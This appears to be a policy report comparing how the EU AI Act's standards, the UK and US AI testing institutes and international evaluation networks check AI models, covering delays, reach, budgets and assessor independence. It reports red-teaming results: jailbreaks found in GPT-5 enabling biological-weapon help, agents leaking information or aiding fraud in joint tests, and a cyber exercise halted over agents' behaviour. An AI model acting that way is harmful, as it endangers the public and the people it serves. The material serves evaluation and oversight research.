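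The shutdown also shows that a testing agreement does not shield a developer from other government action. Anthropic had had an agreement with CAISI since 2024 when it received the directive. The executive order's disclaimer of any mandatory licensing didn't help either, because the government was using a different power. Testing was voluntary in the sense that no law required Anthropic to submit a model to CAISI. But a company deciding whether to refuse a test has to consider what else the same government could do to it, and after June it could no longer regard a shutdown as a remote possibility.

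This probably makes companies more willing to agree to tests. It could also make them less candid, if they fear that a worrying result will reach officials who can take a model offline. Voluntary evaluators depend heavily on that candour. AISI is less exposed to this problem than CAISI, as long as companies believe that AISI has no part in release decisions.

In the summer of 2026, the US government therefore restricted frontier models more severely than the EU had, despite having no law on AI models comparable to the AI Act. It also acted much faster than a case under Article 101 could proceed. But it had published no criteria that developers could use to predict which models it would block, or for how long. Anthropic had to negotiate, whereas a company facing an EU fine can read the preliminary findings, reply to them and go to court.

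Sacks objected for a different reason, arguing that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. On the day of the CNBC report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. "This is how you lose the AI race," Sacks wrote. His argument applies to any restriction that binds only American developers, even one that Congress passed, and it gives the administration a reason to use its powers sparingly. But a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" test can't count on that restraint.

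## How fast each produces usable guidance

A developer can prepare for a test or a legal duty only if it knows what it must show. The European Commission requested technical standards for high-risk AI systems in May 2023, and the first took legal effect in October 2026. AISI and CAISI can test a model and report to its developer within weeks, but other developers may learn little or nothing from the result.

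### Making a harmonised standard

Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards for the AI Act through a joint committee, JTC 21. Their members are national standards bodies, which collect the views of companies, public authorities and civil society in each country. Pouget, Holtman and Emborg (2023), in *Standard Setting*, describe six steps:

1. The Commission writes a request that lists the legal requirements to cover and sets a delivery date. CEN and CENELEC usually accept, even if they doubt that they can meet the date.
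2. Experts in JTC 21's working groups write a draft and have to reach a consensus on it.
3. In the "enquiry", the national bodies vote and comment on the complete draft, and the experts revise it.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote on the revised text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, usually for a fee.
6. The Commission checks the standard against its request and the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

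A company can follow a standard as soon as it is out, but the presumption of conformity begins only with the citation.

Work on the draft can be set back at several points. After a very negative enquiry, the experts may have to rewrite large parts and hold a second enquiry. They may also have to resume drafting if the text fails the formal vote. National bodies often want opposite changes, and a country whose comment the experts reject may vote against the text. The experts sometimes end such a dispute by deleting the passage, but the standard may then no longer cover everything the Commission requested.

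JTC 21 is also unusually large. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries, who have argued about working methods and about who may take part. CEN and CENELEC don't pay them. According to the European Commission, an EU-backed fellowship programme has given over €7 million in total to more than 900 European standards experts, but that averages about €8,000 each, and the programme covers all of information technology.

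High-risk AI is also a hard subject to write standards for, which slows the work. Food safety experts can set a limit for lead in parts per million because they have laboratory tests and decades of experience. Pouget and colleagues doubt that experts on high-risk AI can find similar numbers, since the systems are too varied and new. The standards will probably have to describe how a company should judge whether a risk is acceptable and who should take part, which is harder for 35 countries to agree on than a number.

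European experts normally save time by building on international standards. An international standard for quality management, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed, but its goals and definitions don't match those of the AI Act, so the Commission asked for a new one.

Some of the delay has little to do with AI. CEN and CENELEC have also struggled to deliver standards on time for medical devices and radio equipment.

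### The missed deadlines

JTC 21 first met in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission's request of 22 May 2023 covered ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. The EU published the final Act in July 2024, so for the first 14 months after the request, the experts were drafting standards for a law that could still change.

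In August 2024, JTC 21's chair expected to finish by the end of 2025. By April 2025, CEN and CENELEC had said that some of the work would continue into 2026. They missed the April deadline, but missing it had no automatic consequences. In June, the Commission updated its request to refer to the final Act and moved the deadline to 31 August 2025, less than three months away. The committee missed that deadline too.

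CEN and CENELEC then took emergency measures. On 30 September 2025, their technical board stopped registering proposals for AI standards that the Commission had not requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). Two weeks later, the boards told JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the new target. JTC 21 also set strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

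The boards also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. A provider could therefore gain a presumption of conformity by following a text in which reviewers had already found faults. That may still be better than having no standard, provided the next version doesn't take another three years.

The first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, met the new target. The Commission announced its citation in the Official Journal on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). This was 41 months after the request, almost 18 months after the original deadline, and five and a half years after the Commission proposed the Act.

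EN 18286 covers only one of the ten areas. It can help a recruitment company organise its procedures for testing and changing a CV-screening tool, but the company still has no harmonised standard on risk management, data quality or accuracy. The European Parliament noted in October that all the other requested standards were still in development. JTC 21's total output can overstate progress on the request because it includes unrelated documents. Portail Qualité, a public website in Luxembourg, counts 18 published standards, including one on the competence of professional AI ethicists.

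The schedule remains tight for the risk management standard. CEN-CENELEC's draft, *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026), dates from May 2026, and the German standards body, DIN (2026), held its public enquiry on the draft from 11 September to 11 November. EN 18286 took roughly a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. If the risk management standard takes as long, the Commission will cite it in about September 2027, less than three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Pouget and colleagues thought providers should ideally have a year to prepare.

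### The Digital Omnibus

By the spring of 2025, it was clear that the standards would not be ready by 2 August 2026, when the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. The Commission first said that it might postpone parts of the Act, then proposed doing so in the Digital Omnibus. In the final text, the European Union gave the lack of standards and other guidance and the slow establishment of national authorities as the two main reasons for the new dates. Finishing the standards on time would have removed only one of these obstacles.

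The Official Journal records that Parliament adopted its position on the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. (The European Parliament's briefing instead gives 29 May as the date of adoption.) Parliament and the Council signed the regulation on 8 July, and the Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

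| High-risk systems | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again. The Commission could then fill the gaps with common specifications, or the EU could postpone the duties a second time. Companies may count on another postponement, because those that prepared early for August 2026 spent money their competitors could defer spending.

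Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Omnibus made mostly cosmetic changes and only gave Brussels more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later date doesn't change those demands. But extra time is a reasonable remedy for missing standards if the committee uses it to finish them.

The Commission also proposed reforms on 7 October 2026 to make European standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more of a say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). These aims may conflict, because more participants usually means more comments to resolve.

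Speed is also in tension with openness. JTC 21's experts are not allowed to share their working drafts, so outsiders usually see a text only when the enquiry begins. In November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Small drafting groups and skipped votes save months, but they make it harder to answer the complaint that large technology companies dominate the process.

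### The Code of Practice

The EU produced guidance for frontier models much faster. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the Code of Practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, though this was still about two months after the Act's deadline.

Independent experts drafted the Code after consulting companies and civil society. They did not need approval from national standards bodies, and the Commission and the member states only had to judge whether the Code was adequate. The Omnibus has since removed the Commission's power to give such codes general legal validity through a further legal act. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026 and was directing providers to the Code instead.

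### From a test to public guidance

The institutes can give a developer results before it releases a model, and they have sometimes published reports soon after the release. In 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October, and published a report four weeks later, on 19 November. Their joint report on OpenAI's o1 came 13 days after that model's release.

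Methods can also spread quickly. AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, in May 2024, six months after the government founded the institute. Any developer could download it and run its own tests without waiting for an agreement with AISI.

Other results took longer. AISI published its first trends report in December 2025, two years after its founding, although the report covered models released as recently as October. Explaining a finding can also take much longer than making it. In July 2026, AISI stopped its cyber exercise within an hour of the security alert, but it did not publish its replays of the agents' behaviour until October.

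A quick finding is most useful to the developer of the tested model. If AISI finds a jailbreak, the developer can start working on a fix the same day. Other companies learn about the weakness only if AISI publishes it, and they may not be able to tell from the report whether their own models have the same problem.

In the United States, even this limited flow of public information has shrunk. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out the executive order on cyber testing. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models and sharing results with other agencies. The pause therefore may not have slowed CAISI's findings, but it kept them from most of the companies and researchers who might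 have learned from them.

Some work still reaches the public through CAISI's partners. One example is Scale AI's DualChem chemistry test, although it has no passing score.

Developers might have learned from the framework for the new federal testing procedure which results would worry the government, at least for hacking. The executive order gave agencies about 60 days to develop the framework, and on 4 August companies including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic met officials in Washington to review a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration planned to show the details only to selected companies that might take part. It was unclear whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside criticism or something else. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret,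 voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

The government could keep the cyber benchmark secret and still publish the procedure, the criteria for choosing models and a general description of the tests. A start-up outside the selected group can't use the framework to decide how much time to set aside before a release or which capabilities to measure first.

| Guidance | Starting point | Result | Time | Who can read it |
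|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management standard | Request, May 2023 | Citation, October 2026 | 41 months | Anyone, usually for a fee |
| Risk management standard | Request, May 2023 | Still a draft | Over 42 months so far | Anyone, for a fee |
| Code of Practice | Act in force, August 2024 | Publication, July 2025 | 11 months | Anyone |
| AISI's Inspect software | Institute founded, November 2023 | Release, May 2024 | 6 months | Anyone |
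| US federal testing framework | Executive order, June 2026 | Draft shown to companies, August 2026 | 2 months | Selected companies |

The US government produced the fastest document in the table, but most developers can't use it. Any company can buy a standard and follow it without speaking to an official, though standards take a long time to produce. Inspect and the Code of Practice were produced fairly quickly and are public, but neither gives a developer a presumption of conformity.

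### What a delay of 16 months means

These delays matter more when the technology changes quickly. METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the "time horizon" of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

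The rules for Annex III systems were postponed by 16 months. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow by a factor of about 22 (2^(16/3.6)) over a period that long. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. By 2 December 2027, the same trend would take them to roughly 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks.

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. AISI measured a doubling time of eight months for cyber tasks in 2025, which would mean only fourfold growth over 16 months. A 22-fold increase in time horizon doesn't make a model 22 times as dangerous or as useful, and the trend could slow. But even fourfold growth could make a test obsolete. In June, METR's hardest tasks were already unable to establish an upper limit for Mythos 5.

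The postponement did not affect the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which the Commission began enforcing in August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The calculation instead shows how much frontier models might change during a delay that is fairly ordinary for European standards.

If the Commission requested a standard for testing frontier models in December 2026, and it took as long as the one on quality management, it would arrive in May 2030, after more than 11 doublings at the current rate. The trend is not reliable that far ahead, so the drafters would have to choose tests and thresholds for models whose abilities they could hardly guess. They could instead describe a general process for choosing tests, but developers would still need more frequent guidance on which tests to run.

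A hiring tool is different because its legal duties don't depend on how capable it is. A test of whether a CV-screening tool treats equally qualified men and women alike will be about as relevant in December 2027 as it was in August 2026, and so will guidance on keeping records and letting recruiters overrule the ranking. A standard on these subjects can still be good even if it is late.

The delay still has a downside for job applicants, who for another 16 months will face tools that no one has had to assess under the Act. Some guidance could also become outdated sooner if employers replace simple ranking software with AI agents that interview applicants and negotiate with them. A recruiter can look over a ranked list in a few minutes, but a standard on human oversight written for such lists may be of little help in supervising thousands of simultaneous interviews.

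## Which developers and countries each reaches

The AI Act covers far more developers than a testing agreement, which binds only the developer and the institute that made it. The Act's rules on CV-screening tools will protect job applicants in Lyon even if the tool comes from Texas, but they give applicants in Texas no rights. If a developer repairs a fault found under a testing agreement, however, users in every country get the better model.

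### Whom the AI Act binds

Under Article 2, the Act covers any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, even one with no staff in Europe. It also covers importers and distributors, as well as deployers located in the EU, such as employers.

The EU AI Act reaches further for AI systems, covering a provider or deployer outside the EU if someone in the EU uses its system's output. For example, if a German employer sends job applications to an agency in India, which ranks them with its own software and returns a shortlist, the agency comes under the Act because the employer uses the shortlist in the EU, even though nobody has sold the software there. The rule is meant to "prevent the circumvention of this Regulation", according to Recital 22, quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025).

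The same paper describes possible ways around the Act. One is to have a person pass the software's results to the customer. If a recruiter in India reads the AI's scores and writes the shortlist, the recruiter's agency could argue that the employer is using a human decision. That argument would be weak if the recruiter just copied the ranking, but an authority in Germany might struggle to prove the copying. Developers could also process copyrighted works outside the EU, where it is unclear how far EU copyright law applies.

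Foreign providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. Open-source models that carry no systemic risk are exempt. But if a provider has no assets in Europe and ignores a fine, the main sanction left is to keep its product off the market.

The Act doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, while CAISI's agreements exist largely for national security testing.

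### Fixes travel further than agreements

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in it that would have let users get help with biological weapons, according to an August 2026 article published by CEPA, a think tank. OpenAI fixed all of them before the release, so GPT-5 users in Brazil or Kenya benefited even though neither country took part in the test.

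A Google policy fellow who thinks highly of AISI wrote the article, and the number of vulnerabilities doesn't show how many OpenAI would have found on its own. Still, a fix to GPT-5 plausibly helps users in many countries, because a developer normally offers much the same model everywhere. It doesn't help users of a competitor's model.

### Do EU rules spread worldwide?

Anu Bradford, a law professor, calls the global spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect". Companies that sell in the EU have to follow its rules, and following them everywhere is often cheaper than maintaining two versions of a product.

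*EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) describes how the EU's AI Act could lead to new laws in Guatemala. A Guatemalan company that exports AI to the EU has to comply with the Act. If it makes the same changes for its other customers, that is a "de facto" Brussels effect. The company may then lobby its own government to impose the same rules on its local competitors. If the government agrees, the effect becomes "de jure". The paper also warns that alignment with EU rules could require substantial investment from a country like Guatemala.

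Companies have applied some EU rules worldwide and others only in the EU. Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's data protection law to its customers everywhere in 2018, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C in every market in 2023, after the EU made the connector compulsory. But when another EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores in 2024, it allowed them only in the EU. Making two kinds of phone is expensive, while an app store can easily work differently in each country.

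Some parts of an AI product are easier to vary by market than others. Training a separate frontier model for Europe would cost a great deal, so changes made to a model for European rules should spread to other markets. A company selling recruitment AI could much more easily add instructions, logs and an override button only for European customers. The Brussels effect may therefore be stronger for general-purpose models than for high-risk systems.

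There is still little evidence on the AI Act itself. Euronews' *Brussels Effect* (2026) describes the law as reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo. Most leading American developers have signed at least part of the Code of Practice, and the tests it requires cover models they also sell outside Europe. However, Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act became law, so it is hard to tell how much of their testing they do because of the EU. For high-risk systems, there is almost nothing to measure before December 2027.

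*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) argues that a description of how EU rules spread has turned into a claim that Europe deserves to set them. When a company complies to reduce the risk of losing customers, its compliance doesn't show that it or its home country endorses European values.

Companies can also respond to EU law by withholding or delaying products. In 2024, Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 models that handle images excluded people and companies based in the EU. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU that year, and released them on European iPhones in spring 2025. These cases show that regulation can limit or delay Europeans' access to AI, but they are weak evidence against the AI Act, because Meta's main concern was data protection and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow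 LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) also points to privacy law as a cause of delay.

Some models are unavailable in Europe because of decisions made elsewhere. In 2026, for example, the US government restricted who could use several new American models.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, and large foreign companies must appoint a local representative. Like the EU, South Korea imposes extra duties on sensitive uses such as hiring and medical devices, but it only asks providers of these systems to try to get them certified beforehand. The act's safety duties for powerful models begin at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first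 year. If the act is an example of the Brussels effect, South Korea adopted the EU's categories more fully than its compulsory assessments.

China's 2023 rules cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The official technical guidance calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse. Few Western rules for language models set such a precise passing score, though many of the answers China forbids are political.

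The Chinese rules exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the mainland public. They do little for someone in Europe who downloads a Chinese model and runs it at home. The rules can still affect that person, because the effects of training a model to avoid certain political subjects remain in the published weights.

| Regime | What brings a foreign developer under it |
|---|---|
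| Testing agreement with AISI or CAISI | The developer's own consent |
| EU AI Act | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or use of a system's output there |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | An effect on the Korean market or Korean users |
| China's registration rules | Offering a generative AI service to the public in mainland China |

### Developers outside the agreements

CAISI has announced testing agreements with five American companies, and none with Meta, Amazon or any Chinese developer. The institutes can still test other companies' models if the weights are public, but only after release.

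AISI did this with two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that their hacking abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. People can use a closed model only through its developer, which can monitor them and block attacks.

This gap limits what pre-deployment evaluation can achieve. Suppose AISI finds that a new American model can break into company networks, and the developer adds safeguards. If the gap stays the same, a developer that has no agreement with AISI will release a model with a similar ability about half a year later, and anyone will be able to download it and remove its safeguards. Testing can't keep the ability from attackers for long, but it gives defenders some months to repair their systems.

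The new US federal testing procedure does not close the gap. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the procedure left out open-weight models. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders couldn't check the wording of the exclusion or the reasons for it.

One possible reason is that the procedure assumes an early release to trusted partners, and a company that publishes weights to everyone at once has no such stage. But testing before publication matters most for these models.

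On paper, the AI Act reaches further than voluntary partnerships. The developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk has the full duties under Article 55, even if it is based in Hangzhou. In practice, a Chinese developer that ignored the AI Office might lose its European customers, but the model's weights could remain on servers around the world.

### Washington asks to go first

AISI's access to American models also depends on the American government, as became clear in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 9 September). In the spring, according to CEPA, AISI had been the only body outside the United States with access to evaluate the original Mythos model.

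An explanation emerged two weeks later. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. The official said US testing came first "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

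Anthropic appeared to have complied. It announced that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some American organisations and that it was working with the government to include international partners as soon as possible. The timing of the announcement fits the request, but Anthropic declined to comment when Politico asked about it.

AISI's agreements with the companies gave it no right to access their models, so a request from the US government was enough to stop the tests. In August, Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, had called its partnership with the US government "very robust", according to CEPA.

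On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep testing models before release. When asked whether the change would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

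AISI continued to get substantial cooperation. On 1 December, it published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which describes tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The September interruption was therefore short, but AISI missed the chance to test Mythos 5.1 before release, and another request could have the same effect.

The AI Act would not necessarily have helped. A European authority can demand access to a model on the EU market without US permission, but a model that only American organisations can use is probably not on that market. If the United States restricts a dangerous model more tightly, both AISI and the AI Office may learn less about it.

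### The international network

Governments founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024 to make their testing less dependent on separate arrangements. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and the United Kingdom coordinates it in 2026. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to CEPA, but none of them was among the ten members that met in Seoul in July 2026.

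The network has published three joint tests. According to NIST, members carried out the first in November 2024 by running the same model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, and comparing how differences in method affected the results. The second tested how well safeguards work in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers languages including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, which English-only testing would miss.

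The third exercise, published in July 2025, was the largest. Members tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud, using about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the better of two models behaved safely in at most about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other in at most 35%. In the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversations, the best rates were around 99%. The models and topics differed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that safeguards work much less well when a model acts as an agent.

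The members also found a problem with the common shortcut of using one AI model to grade another. Two grading models disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and were more lenient in most languages. An institute that relied on them would have overstated how safe the agents were.

Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the cybersecurity part of the exercise. Faults in the testing environment affected between 13% and 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so some failures may have been due more to the setup than to the models. The exercise also gave the AI Office practical experience of testing.

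These results were useful to people who build tests, but they couldn't help a government decide about a particular product. The network concealed the models' names, and its members were mainly studying methods. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, though it belongs to the network and is home to most of the leading developers.

Membership also doesn't give every country the ability to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, went from reviewing answers to writing tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the researchers found no record of it running a model. Its work extended the tests to risks and a language that others might have neglected, but it would still depend on someone else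 to repeat those tests.

### Shared methods and mutual recognition

Mutual recognition means one country's authority accepts another country's test result, so a company doesn't have to repeat the test. The EU and Japan, for example, have an agreement covering radio equipment. A designated Japanese body can check a device against EU requirements, and European authorities accept its certificate.

This requires each country to have rules precise enough for a foreign body to apply, though the rules don't have to be identical. The countries must also trust that body's competence and agree on the legal effect of its verdict. Similarly, under the AI Act, assessors from countries that have an agreement with the EU can do the work of notified bodies for high-risk systems.

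The network has so far worked on the earlier problem of getting comparable results. Its first best-practice guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026), tells evaluators to define what they want to measure, use the same scoring criteria for every model, and check automated grades against human judgement. It also notes that the EU's Code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, which is a small sign of European influence on the network's methods.

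The guide covers only automated tests that already exist. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, tests of agents and studies of uplift, which provide much of the evidence on serious risks. It also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, give the same model the same score on a chemistry test, and still disagree about whether that score was acceptable.

Members haven't settled on a common report format either. In AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network reports broad agreement that evaluators should explain their methods and uncertainties, but not on how flexible report templates should be. An authority can hardly accept a foreign report in place of its own without knowing what the report will contain.

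Thurnherr and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AISI and the AI Office could recognise each other's evaluation results, but should work separately when a test required sensitive information or special access to a model. That exception would rule out recognition for many of the tests that are most expensive to duplicate, because neither side could show the other enough evidence to justify its conclusion.

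For now, developers can share test results across borders more easily than governments can. If AISI tests a model before release and the developer includes the findings in its Model Report, the AI Office can use them as evidence without an agreement between governments. The AI Office must still make its own judgement, and it sees AISI's work only if AISI was able to test the model.

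## Who does the checking

An authority that accepts someone else's test result has to trust the people who produced it. In December 2026, the people checking AI included civil servants, nonprofit researchers and employees of private certification firms. Their budgets and technical skills varied widely, and most relied on money or access from someone who might prefer a reassuring answer.

### Money and staff

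CAISI tests some of the world's most advanced models on $10 million a year, compared with roughly $80 million for AISI, according to ABC News. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn seven figures a year, according to Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. At that pay, CAISI's whole budget would cover at most ten of them, with nothing left for computing power.

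AISI can't match those salaries either, but it pays more than most civil service jobs and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. It employed about 250 people in August 2025, around 90 of them technical. Its staff included Geoffrey Irving, who came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who came from OpenAI.

The AI Office recruits under tighter rules. It can hire only EU citizens, faces political pressure to balance nationalities, and takes several months to fill a post, by which time some candidates have accepted other jobs. Transformer found recent openings that paid between $55,000 and $120,000, with low taxes. The office has still attracted some specialists from Google, Oxford and AISI, but at least two of its staff moved to AISI in 2025.

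Most of the AI Office's staff don't supervise frontier models. Shortly before the office gained its enforcement powers, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that it had over 140 staff, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). In late July, the unit's reported size was slightly lower (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The safety unit and a separate unit for regulation and compliance together had 71 people at the start of August, and the Commission expected to add about 40 posts in 2027 (Politis, *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*).

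Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Even if the Commission fills all the new posts and everyone in both units works on those models, the AI Office will be about 50 people short of that number. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in the two units.

Whether 40 safety specialists are too few depends on what the AI Office wants them to do. The Code of Practice's safety chapter was drafted with 5 to 15 providers in mind, which would mean roughly three to eight specialists for each provider. That is probably enough to read a Model Report carefully and ask difficult questions about it, but it is not enough to rerun a large company's tests on every major model. Members of the Scientific Panel could help, but more with a single investigation than with routine testing.

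More money doesn't guarantee better access, as AISI found when it could not test Mythos 5.1 before release. CAISI benefits less from early access if it has too few people to test the models.

### The supply of notified bodies and national authorities

Before a firm can become a notified body under the AI Act, its member state has to choose a notifying authority and set up a procedure. The firm then applies and must show that it has the necessary independence, technical competence, resources and insurance. If the member state is late, the later steps are delayed too.

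Member states were supposed to name their authorities by 2 August 2025. One week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 had announced none, and 21 had not submitted a law to implement the Act, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. French agencies reportedly couldn't agree on how to divide the powers, Luxembourg's parliament was still examining its bill, and an early election had slowed the work in Germany.

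Progress remained slow. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points for the Act covered only eight countries (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). These contact points are market surveillance authorities, so the list is only an indirect sign of how many countries were ready to designate notified bodies. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, took up its role as market surveillance authority on 29 July, almost a year late (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). A draft of the German law, published by the Bundestag, estimated the regulator's staff costs under the law at about €3.7 million a year, more than a third of CAISI's whole budget.

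Article 35 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of notified bodies, which it does through a database called NANDO. Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, said in spring 2026 that firms might not be designated to assess medical AI under the Act until early 2027, because the EU and the member states first had to adopt further rules.

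Assessors would then have roughly a year and a half to obtain their designations and examine every product that needs a certificate by August 2028. Team-NB expected bottlenecks and warned that implementation of the Act for medical devices could fail. It also pointed out that late standards complicate each assessment, since the assessor has no agreed specification to check against. The association would benefit from quick and easy designation for its members. But its members went through a similar process when the EU tightened its rules on medical devices, and Team-NB had already warned in October 2025 that a shortage could "massively hinder" AI regulation, according to Taylor (2025) in *Euro Roundup*.

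Time is even shorter for face recognition, because the duties begin in December 2027. If neither standards nor common specifications are ready by then, a provider that can't find a notified body with free capacity can't legally sell a new system. Fewer notified bodies are needed than the Act's long list of high-risk uses suggests, because internal control covers seven of the eight areas in Annex III.

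A severe shortage of assessors could also become an argument for another postponement, since the European Commission cited delays in designating them when it proposed the first one.

### Who pays and who grants access

| Assessor | Source of money | Source of access |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI and AISI | Their governments | The developer's consent |
| METR | Donations | The developer's consent |
| AI Office | The EU budget | The AI Act |
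| Notified body | The provider it assesses | The provider's application, on terms set by the AI Act |
| National Security Agency, under Executive Order 14409 | The US government | The developer's consent |

An evaluator that needs a developer's consent has a reason not to upset the developer. If AISI published a harsh report naming a company, the company could provide its next model later or allow less time to test it. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and both AISI and METR have published findings that embarrassed developers. But the most likely effect would be hard to see from outside, because an evaluator might leave a company's name out of a report or describe a weakness in milder terms.

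A notified body has firmer rights of access, but the provider chooses and pays it. According to Jacobs and colleagues, scholars have criticised the AI Act for entrusting assessments to private firms hired by the companies they assess. A firm known for strictness may lose business to a more lenient competitor. The relationship can also last for years, through repeated audits and renewals.

To limit this conflict of interest, EU law requires a notified body to be independent of the provider and bars it from offering consultancy services that could compromise its judgement. Its subcontractors must meet the same requirements. The notifying authority monitors it, often with help from the national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority. These rules should prevent the worst conflicts, such as a firm certifying a system it helped to design, but they can't remove a notified body's wish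 to keep its clients.

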